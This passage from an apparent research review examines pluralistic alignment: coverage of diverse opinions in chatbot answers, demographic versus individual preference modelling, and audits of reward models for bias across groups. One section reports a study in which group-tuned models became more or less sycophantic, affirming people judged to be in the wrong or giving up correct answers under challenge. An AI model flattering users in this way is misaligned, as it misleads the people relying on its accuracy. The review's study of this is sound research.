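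Lake and colleagues then had GPT-4 classify the answers to the yes-or-no questions. Most of the original model's answers took one side, whereas the chat model gave both sides far more often. Responses from the original model that contained information missing from the chat model's response were usually unhelpful. They conclude that alignment training moved diversity from between answers to within each answer, so distributional pluralism fell and Overton pluralism rose.

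In a further test, Lake and colleagues gave the original model a few example answers and a summary of what the chat model had written. On the open-ended questions, the closest of its five responses was about as similar to the chat model's answer as the chat model's answers were to each other. This suggests that training mainly selected and combined material the original model could already produce. A view missing from the original model would presumably stay missing, but Lake and colleagues say their analysis doesn't cover such gaps.

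The evidence that nothing useful was lost has a weakness, because GPT-4 judged both what was missing and whether the response containing it was helpful. If GPT-4 undervalued a minority's view, losing that view would look like an improvement. Llama 2 Chat was also trained on example answers, so the change can't be attributed to its reward models alone.

Giving both sides isn't always better. One of the questions, for example, asks whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. Wu and Bodhwani propose that tests of Overton pluralism should measure validity as well as coverage. Coverage is the share of people's views that a response includes, and validity is the share of the response's views that people support or consider defensible. If a response includes three of four supported views and three that nobody holds, its coverage is 75% but its validity is only 50%. Measuring validity still doesn't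 exclude popular falsehoods. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if a significant part of the population agrees with it, a standard that anyone who puts quality first would reject for questions of fact.

### Do people find their views in the answers?

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, put the question to people instead of GPT-4. They used 60 questions on political and personal subjects, 45 of them from PRISM. The final version of the study includes results from 1,208 people chosen to represent the United States. Each person answered three questions in their own words, rated how well eight models' responses represented their view, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar opinions. They counted an opinion as covered if the people who held it rated the response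 at least 4 out of 5 on average.

On average, a response covered 39% of the opinions on a question, and the averages for the eight models ranged from 35% to 41%. Weighting each opinion by the number of people who held it raised the overall average to 48%, so the responses tended to cover the more popular opinions. In the paper's example, participants held six distinct opinions on a question about gun control. A response covering only two of the six, support for stricter laws (held by 61%) and a mixed position (held by 5%), would score 33% unweighted and 66% weighted.

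Poole-Dayan and colleagues didn't test any model before its alignment training, so their results don't refute Lake and colleagues. Training may well have raised coverage to 39% from a lower level. But the results do show that single answers are still far from representing everyone. They also show why giving "both" sides may not be enough, since people can hold six opinions on a question that seems to have two.

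The exact figures are less certain than they seem, because only about 60 people answered each question. The coverage of an opinion held by 5% of them depends on about three people's ratings. Participants may also give a low rating to a response that describes their view fairly but briefly among several others, even though such a response meets the definition of Overton pluralism. On the 15 political questions, OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most opinions, although an earlier study had ranked it the second most politically slanted model. More neutral responses tended to cover somewhat fewer opinions (a correlation of −0.41), which suggests that feeling represented by an answer is different from finding it balanced.

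Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried replacing each person's ratings on the political questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but they replaced the ratings for only one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each comparison still came from people. When all eight scores are predicted, the rank correlation with the human scores is only about 0.26 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first, so the predictions aren't yet a safe substitute for asking people.

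Whether a model gives a balanced answer may also depend on what the user has already said. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* describes a test that breaks people's free-form responses into claims and checks how many of those claims a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief. Since users often reveal what they think, tests whose questions don't reveal the user's beliefs, including the two above, may overestimate the range of views people see.

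### A moral-reasoning experiment

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, started from the hypothesis that training methods that preserve several good answers would work better on moral questions. They used MoReBench, a set of moral problems with human-written rubrics that list points a response should make or avoid. One part presents practical dilemmas, and the other asks for reasoning within an ethical theory such as utilitarianism. The reward is the weighted share of desirable points that a response makes minus the weighted share of undesirable ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. A small language model trained to imitate GPT-5's marking scored the responses.

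Four of the methods they compared maximise the average reward. The fifth, FlowRL, instead trains the policy to match a distribution in which each response has a probability proportional to exp(b · reward), where b is a constant. Zhang and colleagues applied all five to two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, and obtained these average scores for single responses:

| Method | Dilemmas, Qwen | Dilemmas, Llama | Theories, Qwen | Theories, Llama |
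|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO (maximises) | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO (maximises) | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ (maximises) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DAPO (maximises) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL (matches a distribution) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

DAPO came first in every column, so preserving variety was not necessary for a high score. But FlowRL beat PPO, the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, in all four columns and came second overall in three. The four maximising methods differ more from one another than FlowRL does from DAPO, the best of them. The comparison also favours maximisation, because it measures average reward and not the variety of answers.

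To explain the result, Zhang and colleagues mapped 500 high-scoring responses to each of several questions by meaning. In the six cases they show, answers to mathematical problems formed several clusters, whereas answers to moral problems mostly formed one. In one moral dilemma, a brand offered a fashion blogger career opportunities in exchange for praising a poor dress. Responses from three of the methods, including FlowRL, all weighed the two options and recommended writing an honest, constructive review and contacting the brand privately.

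Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that good moral answers resemble one another, but the rubrics could equally have produced the resemblance. If responses earn points for considering everyone affected and recommending something practical, those that follow a single template can earn most of the points.

The experiment can't show much about demographic disagreement. A response gets the same reward whoever reads it, and the data contain no judgements by different groups to compare with that reward. FlowRL's target distribution comes from those rewards, so it doesn't reflect how many people hold each opinion. It has the same form as the exact solution of RLHF's objective, except that it leaves out the starting model. If residents and commuters would write different rubrics for an answer about the car-free centre, someone has to settle that difference before training begins.

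The marking was also less reliable where the standard for a good answer depends on the ethical theory. The small judge agreed with GPT-5, itself a stand-in for human markers, 87% of the time on the dilemmas but only 69% on the theories. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that "diversity" can also mean attention to minorities, and that they studied only the variety of high-reward answers. Their results support maximising the reward when people already agree on the rubric, but don't help decide whose judgement the rubric should contain.

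### Leaving the variety to competition

People can also choose between models, so perhaps no single model has to suit everyone. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) use game theory to examine this idea in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. In their game, companies first commit to how their chatbots will converse. Each user then picks a chatbot, talks to it and makes a decision. The companies have their own interests in what users decide, as a drug manufacturer would if its chatbot advised doctors.

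Collina and colleagues prove that if companies can tailor their chatbots to each person, every user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned chatbot that has only the information all the companies share. The main requirement is that each user's interests are roughly a mixture, with no negative weights, of what the various companies want that user to do. The companies' biases can then offset one another, so no company has to share any user's aims. Each company's interests must also split into separate parts for separate users. The result holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no company can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. If a user were badly served, some company could gain by offering that person something better without affecting its other users.

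The guarantee can fail if each company has to offer everyone the same chatbot. For example, two users might need the same piece of information and do nothing without it. The first company gains 1 unit if the first user acts correctly and 3 if the second does nothing. The second company's gains are the same with the users swapped. If either company reveals the information, both users will act on it, and each company will get 1 unit instead of 3. Both companies therefore withhold it and the users learn nothing, even though each company would have liked to inform one of them.

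Collina and colleagues restore the guarantee for shared chatbots under stricter conditions. Each company's interests must be a non-negative mixture of the users' interests, and one version of the result also requires that companies be able to reveal everything they know. Even then, adding a user with different preferences can leave existing users worse off, which doesn't happen when companies tailor their chatbots to each user.

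This makes competition a poor defence of a single reward score. A policy trained on that score resembles the shared chatbot unless the prompt reveals something about the user. The more reliable guarantee applies to chatbots that adapt to each person. It also depends on users finding out which chatbot serves them best, but they may not notice when an answer leaves out something they would have wanted to know.

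Collina and colleagues tested their conditions on OpinionQA, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. Weighted combinations of models matched the groups' survey answers better than the best single model or a simple average, and adding models improved the match. Some groups remained consistently harder to match than others. The models weren't competing, so this experiment tests whether the conditions are plausible, not whether competition produces the promised result.

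The study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues gives a more direct estimate of how much choice helps. If people could always find the most representative of the eight models' responses, coverage would rise from 39% to 69% of opinions, or 77% when weighted by the number of people who hold them. Models seem to differ enough for choice to be valuable, but no model would represent nearly a third of the opinions. The true share of unrepresented opinions could be higher, because with so few raters per opinion, some will have passed the threshold for one of the eight models by luck.

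## The view that demographic groups are the wrong unit

A chatbot that adapts to each user doesn't need to know the user's demographic group. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) call for "individualistic alignment", in which a system infers a person's values from their own statements and choices. They object that sorting people into groups first obscures individual differences and risks stereotyping. If they are right, replacing one average for everybody with one average per group would still obscure the differences within each group.

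The strength of this objection depends on how well group labels predict people's preferences. In the car-free example, guessing that everyone prefers A is right 60% of the time, while guessing A for residents and B for commuters is right 80% of the time. Real demographic groups seldom differ this much.

### How much a label reveals

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a study in which people in five countries chose between responses that leaned towards opposite ends of two scales of cultural values. Most people in each country were near the middle, but a substantial share fell into every combination of the two scales.

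Demographic groups can differ on average even when membership in a group is a poor guide to any one person's judgement. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate how harmful they found AI-generated images. A woman gave a higher rating than a man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest gap between ethnic groups was between Black and White raters, with a probability of 0.57. These differences are statistically significant, but using them to guess which of two people gave the higher rating would work little better than chance. Rastogi and colleagues nonetheless call demographics a "crucial proxy" for people's viewpoints. Narrower groups were sometimes more cohesive. Black raters agreed with each other 1.12 times as much as they agreed with other people, and for the youngest Black raters the ratio was 1.39.

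Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tests whether demographics explain how PRISM participants used the rating slider. The method, per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, keeps a shared reward model but converts its scores into ratings separately for each person:

rating by person j = slopeⱼ · r(x, y) + offsetⱼ + error

If two responses score 1 and 2, a person with a slope of 5 and an offset of 70 should rate them 75 and 80, while someone with a slope of 20 and an offset of 40 should rate them 60 and 80. Estimates based on a few ratings are unreliable, so the method pulls each person's slope and offset towards the average, most strongly for people with little data. Compared with using one slope and offset for everybody, the method reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points on PRISM's 100-point scale.

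Raj then used analysis of variance to test whether the slopes and offsets differed by age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English. After a correction for the number of tests, only the link between gender and offset remained significant. Gender accounted for 1.8% of the variation in offsets (η² = 0.018). Raj concludes that demographic groups can't replace individual calibration.

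That conclusion holds for how people use the slider, but it applies less to which responses they prefer. Changing someone's offset never changes the order of two responses, and neither does changing their slope as long as it stays positive. The method therefore predicted people's choices with 68.3% accuracy, the same as the shared reward model. The slope does partly reflect agreement with the reward model, since someone who regularly preferred low-scoring responses would have a slope near or below zero. But it averages over all of a person's conversations, so commuters could disagree with the model's scores on the car-free centre, agree with its scores on everything else, and still have ordinary slopes.

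### Predicting what one person will say

A more direct test is whether a demographic label improves predictions of an individual's judgements. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans rated texts for qualities such as offensiveness and politeness. They trained Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict each rating. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary identification number.

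When the model predicted how annotators from its training data would judge new texts, demographics improved the predictions, but each annotator's identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identification number made no substantial difference. When the annotators were new, demographics added almost nothing. Orlikowski and colleagues traced the earlier improvement mainly to annotators with a unique combination of attributes. The model had used the combination to identify individual annotators rather than learning how people with those attributes tend to judge.

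The result may not extend to every attribute or task. The datasets had no shared information on political views. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics helped more than identification numbers. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, and their education and experience of toxicity helped explain systematic disagreement.

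Political affiliation is an important exception. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared demographics with a person's past ratings and with a "value profile", a short description of their values that a language model writes from those ratings. Demographics generally added little, but political affiliation was highly predictive on OpinionQA. Demographic labels may therefore be most informative on the contested public questions where people worry most about losing minority views. The study also included PRISM, but with too few ratings for a firm conclusion about preferences between chatbot responses.

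Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues also clustered people by their value profiles. On OpinionQA and a dataset of toxicity ratings, eight clusters predicted people's judgements about as well as individual profiles did, and better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. So people did fall into a few groups on these questions, but demographics identified those groups poorly, which is evidence for choosing different groups rather than abandoning them.

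Jiang and colleagues' experiment supports their position less strongly than they suggest. They asked GPT-4o to predict people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. It was right 54.8% of the time with no information about the person, 60.3% with demographics alone, 60.6% with 50 of the person's other answers and 63.5% with 200. Demographics therefore improved accuracy nearly as much as 50 answers did. When the options were more finely divided, demographics gave better predictions than 200 answers, 40.7% against 35.6%.

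GPT-4o also seems to have used the information badly. Always choosing the most common answer worldwide would have been right 65.0% of the time on the broader options, more often than GPT-4o was in any of these conditions. Jiang and colleagues reached 73.7% with a simple method that finds the respondents whose other answers are most similar to the person's and takes their majority view. People's past answers therefore contain much information that GPT-4o didn't use, but the experiment doesn't include an equally good method that uses only demographics.

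### What models do with a demographic profile

If demographic labels reveal little about individuals, a model that relies on them may attribute much the same opinions to everyone in a group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and 55 of its questions, five from each of 11 subject areas. Seven language models answered the questions with no information about the user, with a profile giving attributes such as age, education and occupation, or after a conversation that mentioned the same attributes. This tests steerable pluralism in the trained models, not reward scores.

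They measured alignment by the correlation between a model's answers for a person and that person's real answers, averaged over people. Their second measure, the homogenisation rate, compares distances from the centre of the person's group:

homogenisation rate = share of people for whom ‖m − c‖ < ‖h − c‖

Here m is the list of the model's answers for a person, h is the person's real answers and c is the group's median answer to each question. The rate is the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the group's median answers than the person's real answers are. Zhong and colleagues averaged this rate over six ways of grouping people. Replacing the model's answers with those of another real member of the group gives a rate of about 50%.

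| Model | Alignment, no information | Alignment, profile | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55% | 44% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 67% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83% | 72% |

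Profiles improved alignment for five of the seven models, and all five had homogenisation rates above the human baseline. To check whether demographics were involved, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. For the same five models, the real rate was significantly higher than the shuffled rates on all six attributes. Some of the excess may still come from something other than group stereotypes. Shuffled groups have centres close to that of the whole population, so a model that made everyone more average would also score highly after shuffling.

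A high rate isn't always a mistake, either. When a model has only a person's group label, its best guess is usually the group's typical answer. In the car-free example, predicting A for every resident is right 90% of the time. Predicting A for a random 90% of residents and B for the rest preserves the split, but is right only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Guessing accurately from little information therefore requires some homogenisation. But this doesn't explain why five of the seven models exaggerated the differences between groups when given profiles.

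Conversations lowered the homogenisation rate for every model, from an average of 66% to 44%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a short label leads a model to retrieve a group stereotype, which the details of a conversation can override. The effect varied in a smaller test on career advice, where GPT-5.1's rate was still 81% after three turns but 24% after five, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed above 70%.

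However, a model's answers can move away from the group's centre without moving closer to the person's views. GPT-5 wrote the users' side of these conversations from their demographic profiles, so any further personal details were invented. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3, alignment was lower after a conversation than with no information. Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations from PRISM, and three of the four models tested moved significantly further from the group centres. That test measured only the distance from the centres, not whether the answers matched what the participants believed.

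Real information about a person's values didn't help in the one case Zhong and colleagues tried. When they added statements based on the person's own survey answers to the profile, GPT-5.1's rate rose from 81% to 93%. They suspect the statements acted as further clues to the person's group, and they treat the result as preliminary.

### Training a model to speak for a group

Developers can also build a group's opinions into the model itself. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied the side effects, particularly sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They used OpinionQA and three methods to adapt four small models to each of 13 American groups, producing 156 versions. The most effective method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without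 a separate reward model. The preferred response always expressed the group's most common answer. A model trained this way on the commuters' answers would learn to oppose the car-free centre, although 30% of them support it.

This method improved every group's match, but unequally. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly doubled the gap. The effect on sycophancy also differed by group. One test used online posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Models trained on Republican answers affirmed these people less than before, while most of those trained on Democratic answers affirmed them more. In another test, however, the Democratic versions gave up fewer correct answers when a user challenged them. Neither test contained clues to the user's group.

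Zhao and colleagues warn against combining their seven measures of sycophancy into one score, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Nine of the 52 versions trained by direct preference optimisation looked almost unchanged on the combined score, even though at least one measure had moved by more than a standard deviation.

The study doesn't show that demographic groups cause these side effects, because Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once and didn't compare the demographic groups with randomly chosen ones. They suggest that comparison as a next step. They also note that a model may affirm someone more because it has learned a group's moral views, not because it has become more deferential.

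### Groups as a way of checking who is served

Those who defend using demographic groups can accept most of this evidence, because a label that barely helps to predict individuals can still reveal unequal treatment. Wu and Bodhwani argue that demographic attributes are most defensible for defining a population and auditing how well a model represents it. Suppose a reward model agrees with 64% of one group's choices and 60% of another's, and the groups are the same size. Group membership explains less than 0.2% of the variance in whether the model agrees with a choice. But the model gets four more of every hundred choices wrong for the second group, and with 10,000 independent choices from each group, that gap is nearly six times its standard error.

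Methods that treat people as individuals also need this kind of check. Raj's method made predictions worse for 28% of participants, and it needs at least five ratings from a person before it beats the shared conversion. It pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average. If those people come disproportionately from under-represented groups, the method may serve those groups worse. Raj recommends an audit of minority raters where unusual judgements matter, which would require group labels.

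Groups can also help predict the spread of opinion in a population, which is a different task from predicting one person's view. The method in *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) generates perspectives for different demographic groups and combines their predictions, which improved its estimates on questions that divide people.

People who defend demographic groups as a tool for audits still concede that a group label is a poor basis for deciding what a particular user thinks. They also concede that equal results across groups aren't enough, because a policy can leave out the same minority view in every group.

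An audit by age and gender would miss the dispute between residents and commuters if both had the same mix of ages and genders. Grouping people by their past judgements, as Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues did, might reveal it. But this requires several judgements linked to each person, which most preference datasets don't provide.

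## Whether reward models agree with some groups more than others

Auditors of reward models mostly group people by labels that surveys already record, such as age, religion and income. Elle compared reward scores with the spread of opinion in each group. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) counted how often a reward model ranks two responses in the same order as the people who rated them. Both audits found differences between groups, but they used different measures, and some of the largest differences are based on very few people.

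### Reading an opinion from a reward score

Elle tested seven open reward models that had done well on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, and ran them between March and November 2024. They are old by now, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. Elle used the softmax function to turn their scores for the possible answers to each of 493 OpinionQA questions into percentages:

share of answer c = exp(r(q, c)) / (sum of exp(r(q, c′)) over all the answers c′)

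These percentages are the reward model's "opinion distribution". Its alignment with a group is:

alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance / largest possible distance)

The distance is between the model's percentages and the group's, so a score of 1 means they are identical. For OpinionQA, Elle used a distance that accounts for the order of the answers, so "very good" is closer to "somewhat good" than to "very bad". For PRISM, Elle used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores order.

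Alignment depended much more on the reward model than on the group. On PRISM, alignment with the participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for a model built on Pythia, an open language model. The ranking of groups by alignment varied less from model to model. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. People from the American South with less formal education were among those the models matched best, while the models matched people with more extreme political views less closely.

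The agreement between models was strong for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), and weak for ethnicity (0.30) and US citizenship (0.05). The citizenship figure is less informative because there are only two groups, so any two models either agree completely or disagree completely. An average of 0.05 results when five of the seven models lean one way and two lean the other. On PRISM, which is closer to how people use chatbots, no attribute had a correlation above 0.66 and one was as low as 0.08. The evidence that reward models rank groups in a similar order therefore comes mainly from American survey questions.

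### Is a softmax over scores an opinion?

Using a softmax to turn reward scores into percentages is reasonable because, with two answers, the softmax is the Bradley–Terry formula. The percentages are then the model's prediction of the share of annotators who would choose each answer. With more answers, they are a natural extension of that prediction. This interpretation assumes that the gaps between scores are still the right size when the responses are bare survey answers, which look little like the chatbot responses that reward models usually learn from.

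The alignment measure is a bigger problem, because it favours reward models with small gaps. Suppose that 60% of people choose answer A and 40% choose B. Four reward models would get these results under the measure Elle used for PRISM:

| Reward model's percentages (A / B) | Answer with the higher score | Alignment with the 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | A | 1.00 |
| 50 / 50 | Neither | 0.91 |
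| 40 / 60 | B | 0.83 |
| 98 / 2 | A | 0.57 |

A model with no preference comes second, and a model that prefers the less popular answer places above one that ranks the answers correctly but scores them too far apart. Some of the spread from 0.732 to 0.930 may therefore reflect only the scale of each model's scores.

Elle puts more weight on rankings than on absolute alignment, arguing that reward models with the same rankings would produce the same policy. Under the standard objective, however, the policy also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards.

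Small gaps could also explain why different models put the groups in a similar order. If a model's percentages are nearly flat, it will best match the groups whose answers are most evenly spread, regardless of what they believe. Groups with strong and uniform views would come last, which would fit the poor results for people with more extreme politics. One could check this by giving every answer the same score and seeing how the groups rank.

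Elle also tried to make the reward models judge from a particular group's point of view. Before each question, the prompt described a person, told the model to answer as that person, or included a survey question about the person's background with the answer filled in. The effects were statistically significant but small (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), and in most cases the models matched a group better without the added text. On a test that pairs stereotyped sentences with ones that contradict the stereotype, adding a persona made two of the five models more likely to reward the stereotype. So adding "answer as if you were a commuter" to the prompt would probably not have produced a commuter's scores, at least with this generation of models.

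### How often the rankings match

Li and colleagues avoided the problem of scale by comparing only the order of ratings. They split each PRISM participant's ratings into pairs and counted a match whenever the reward model gave the participant's higher-rated response the higher score. They tested nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. For each of nine attributes, they calculated the agreement disparity, which is the largest gap in agreement between any two groups.

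| Attribute | Groups compared | People in the smallest group | Agreement disparity across the nine models | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 10 | 3 | 7.8–16.1 points | 8 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 5 | 4.2–11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 8 | 3.5–8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 9 | 43 | 2.7–8.1 | 8 |
| Marital status | 4 | 21 | 2.0–7.3 | 7 |
| Education | 8 | 3 | 2.5–6.0 | 2 |
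| Gender | 3 | 20 | 0.8–5.6 | 4 |
| Age | 6 | 95 | 1.0–5.4 | 8 |
| Employment | 7 | 43 | 1.3–5.3 | 8 |

The last column counts the models for which a chi-squared test gave a p-value below 0.05. This happened in 58 of the 81 tests, whereas chance alone should have produced about four.

Religion has by far the largest gaps, but it also has ten groups, some of them tiny. PRISM includes 3 Sikh participants, 5 Hindus and 6 followers of folk religions. The gap between the highest and lowest results tends to grow with the number of groups compared, even if the reward model treats everybody alike.

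Suppose that a reward model's true rate of agreement is 65% for every group, and that each group supplies n independent comparisons. The standard error of a group's measured rate is:

√(0.65 · 0.35 / n)

With 150 comparisons per group, the standard error of each group's agreement rate is 3.9 points. If the reward model actually agreed equally with every group, standard extreme-value statistics would still give an expected gap of about 1.1 standard errors (4.4 points) between two groups, 1.7 (6.6 points) between the highest and lowest of three, and 3.1 (12 points) between the highest and lowest of ten. With 10,000 comparisons per group, the expected gap among ten groups would be only 1.5 points.

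In the audit, for example, RISE-Judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, had a disparity of 10.1 points for religion, but the p-value was 0.22, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. Eurus-RM had a disparity of only 5.1 points for location, but the p-value was below one in a million because even the smallest region had 43 participants. The evidence of unequal agreement is therefore stronger for location and ethnicity than for religion, where the gaps are much larger.

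Even the significant results call for some caution, because a chi-squared test treats every comparison as independent. Each participant rated answers to nearly 20 prompts, and a person with unusual tastes will disagree with the reward model repeatedly. Data from three Sikhs can't show much about how often a reward model agrees with Sikhs in general, however many responses those three rate. A test that resampled whole participants would give larger p-values, particularly for the small groups.

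Since PRISM participants chose their own topics, a reward model could also agree less with one group because it is generally less reliable on the subjects that group asked about. Li and colleagues give some reason to think that the groups do want different things. In PRISM's opening survey, Black participants gave more weight than others to creativity, variety and personalisation. The importance people attached to such qualities varied most by religion, location and ethnicity, which are also the attributes that Li and colleagues single out in the audit. But a survey answer about the importance of creativity doesn't establish that a reward model misjudged a particular response.

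### What might cause the gaps

Li and colleagues suspect that the gaps come from who labelled the training data, since some regions supply far more annotators than others. They couldn't check this directly because developers seldom record who their annotators were. RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B provide indirect evidence, since they start from the same language model but learned from different mixtures of preference data. RM-Mistral-7B has larger disparities for location (8.1 points against 5.1) and English proficiency (11.1 against 6.6), but a smaller one for marital status (2.2 against 5.1). So changing the data seems to widen some gaps and narrow others, as well as change their overall size.

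Li and colleagues also suggest, with reservations, that larger reward models are fairer, but their figures offer little support for this. Averaged over the nine attributes, the disparity was lowest for the 7-billion-parameter RISE-Judge, at 4.4 points, and highest for a 13-billion-parameter model from the Tulu family, at 6.6. The 27-billion-parameter model averaged 5.0 points and had the largest single gap in the audit, 16.1 points for religion.

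### Rewards for imagined members of a group

Li and colleagues separately tested whether reward models favour what some groups would say. They took questions from a set of 710 controversial topics, such as whether to legalise internet gambling. They told language models such as GPT-4o to imagine being, for example, Muslim, and to answer in no more than 50 words. A reward model scored the answers, and the researchers averaged the scores for each group.

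Answers from an imagined non-religious person received an average reward of −6.33, compared with −6.94 for a Christian, −7.08 for a Muslim and −7.23 for a Buddhist. Answers for non-binary people averaged −6.02, compared with −5.57 for men and −5.47 for women. Li and colleagues conclude that the reward model treats religious and non-binary perspectives unfavourably.

However, GPT-4o wrote these answers, not Muslim or non-binary people. The test therefore measures how a reward model scores a language model's impression of a group, and Zhong and colleagues found that such impressions exaggerate group differences for most of the models they tested. The averages also suggest that the instructions affected the scores. Every religious category, including the non-religious and the agnostic, scored lower than every gender category. Non-religious men belong to one category of each kind, so group membership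 alone can't explain the gap. Asking GPT-4o to answer with religion in mind probably led it to write answers that scored lower, perhaps because it brought religion into questions about gambling.

Li and colleagues offer as confirmation a second dataset of statements by governments and other institutions on civic matters such as disability rights. Statements from Italy received an average reward of 2.24, compared with 0.70 for Canada and 0.65 for Australia. But in the test with imagined people, Northern America had one of the highest averages, so the two results don't suggest the same geographical bias. The statements also differ in topic and wording, either of which could affect the reward.

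Synthetic opinions are a common shortcut in this field. Li and colleagues list an earlier group-fairness benchmark, by Song and colleagues, that also used synthetic data and tested eight reward models on one attribute. The shortcut matters more when developers train on synthetic data. Li and colleagues do this in FaRM, their proposed fix, which trains a reward model to score the imagined groups' answers equally.

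### Telling a divided audience from a united one

In a well-fitted reward model, the gaps between scores reflect how much people disagree. Counting matches can't show whether this is true of a given model, only whether it ranks responses as a group does. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the gaps reflect disagreement in practice.

The developers of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had published only combined labels, but researchers later obtained the individual judgements behind them. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses, and in HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response. After setting aside cases where annotators had only slight preferences, the researchers found that annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

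The researchers then read a sample of the divisive pairs and classified the causes of disagreement, often finding more than one. Length or level of detail contributed to 38% of the MultiPref examples and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, formatting to 20% and 32%, and ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed, contributed to 14% and 24%. This counts against the view that most disagreement is noise, though the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and didn't ask the annotators. It also suggests that much disagreement in ordinary preference data concerns style, and people who share a preference for shorter answers need not share an age group or a religion.

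Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B. One version learned from the majority's choice for each pair, and another from every annotator's choice. For pairs that the models hadn't seen, the researchers calculated the probability that each model's scores implied for its own preferred response:

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
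|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Annotators were divided | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Most annotators saw a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

Training on every annotator's judgements made the reward models less confident overall, but hardly helped them distinguish divisive pairs from the rest. The reward gaps were clearly smaller only when most people had no preference. So the models could partly detect indifference, but they scored pairs on which people had strong, conflicting preferences much like pairs on which people agreed.

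Another of their measures shows the failure more clearly. It is how often a pair that divided annotators has a smaller score gap than a pair on which they agreed. For the Bradley–Terry models, this was between 44% and 49% of the time, slightly less often than chance. The models otherwise performed reasonably, matching annotators' individual choices about two-thirds of the time.

These results limit the conclusions we can draw from the theory of a well-fitted reward model. Zhang and colleagues' models couldn't reliably predict how people would split over new responses, even when their training data contained the dissenting votes. This may be because the features that shape people's preferences also divide them. If most people like long answers and a minority strongly dislikes them, a reward model may learn the majority's preference long before it learns how many people don't share it.

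The contrast between agreed and divided pairs is also weaker than it sounds, because four annotators are too few to establish a consensus. If 80% of the population prefers A, four annotators will all choose A 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Some of the agreed pairs would therefore have divided a larger group. The MultiPref comparison used only 127 agreed and 178 divided pairs, and the reward models were small by current standards. A newer model trained on much more data might do better.

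### Twenty-five raters for every response

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected far more judgements of each response. They took 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts and had 25 people rate each response from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. They also collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of responses. They compared each response's average human rating with its scores from six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench.

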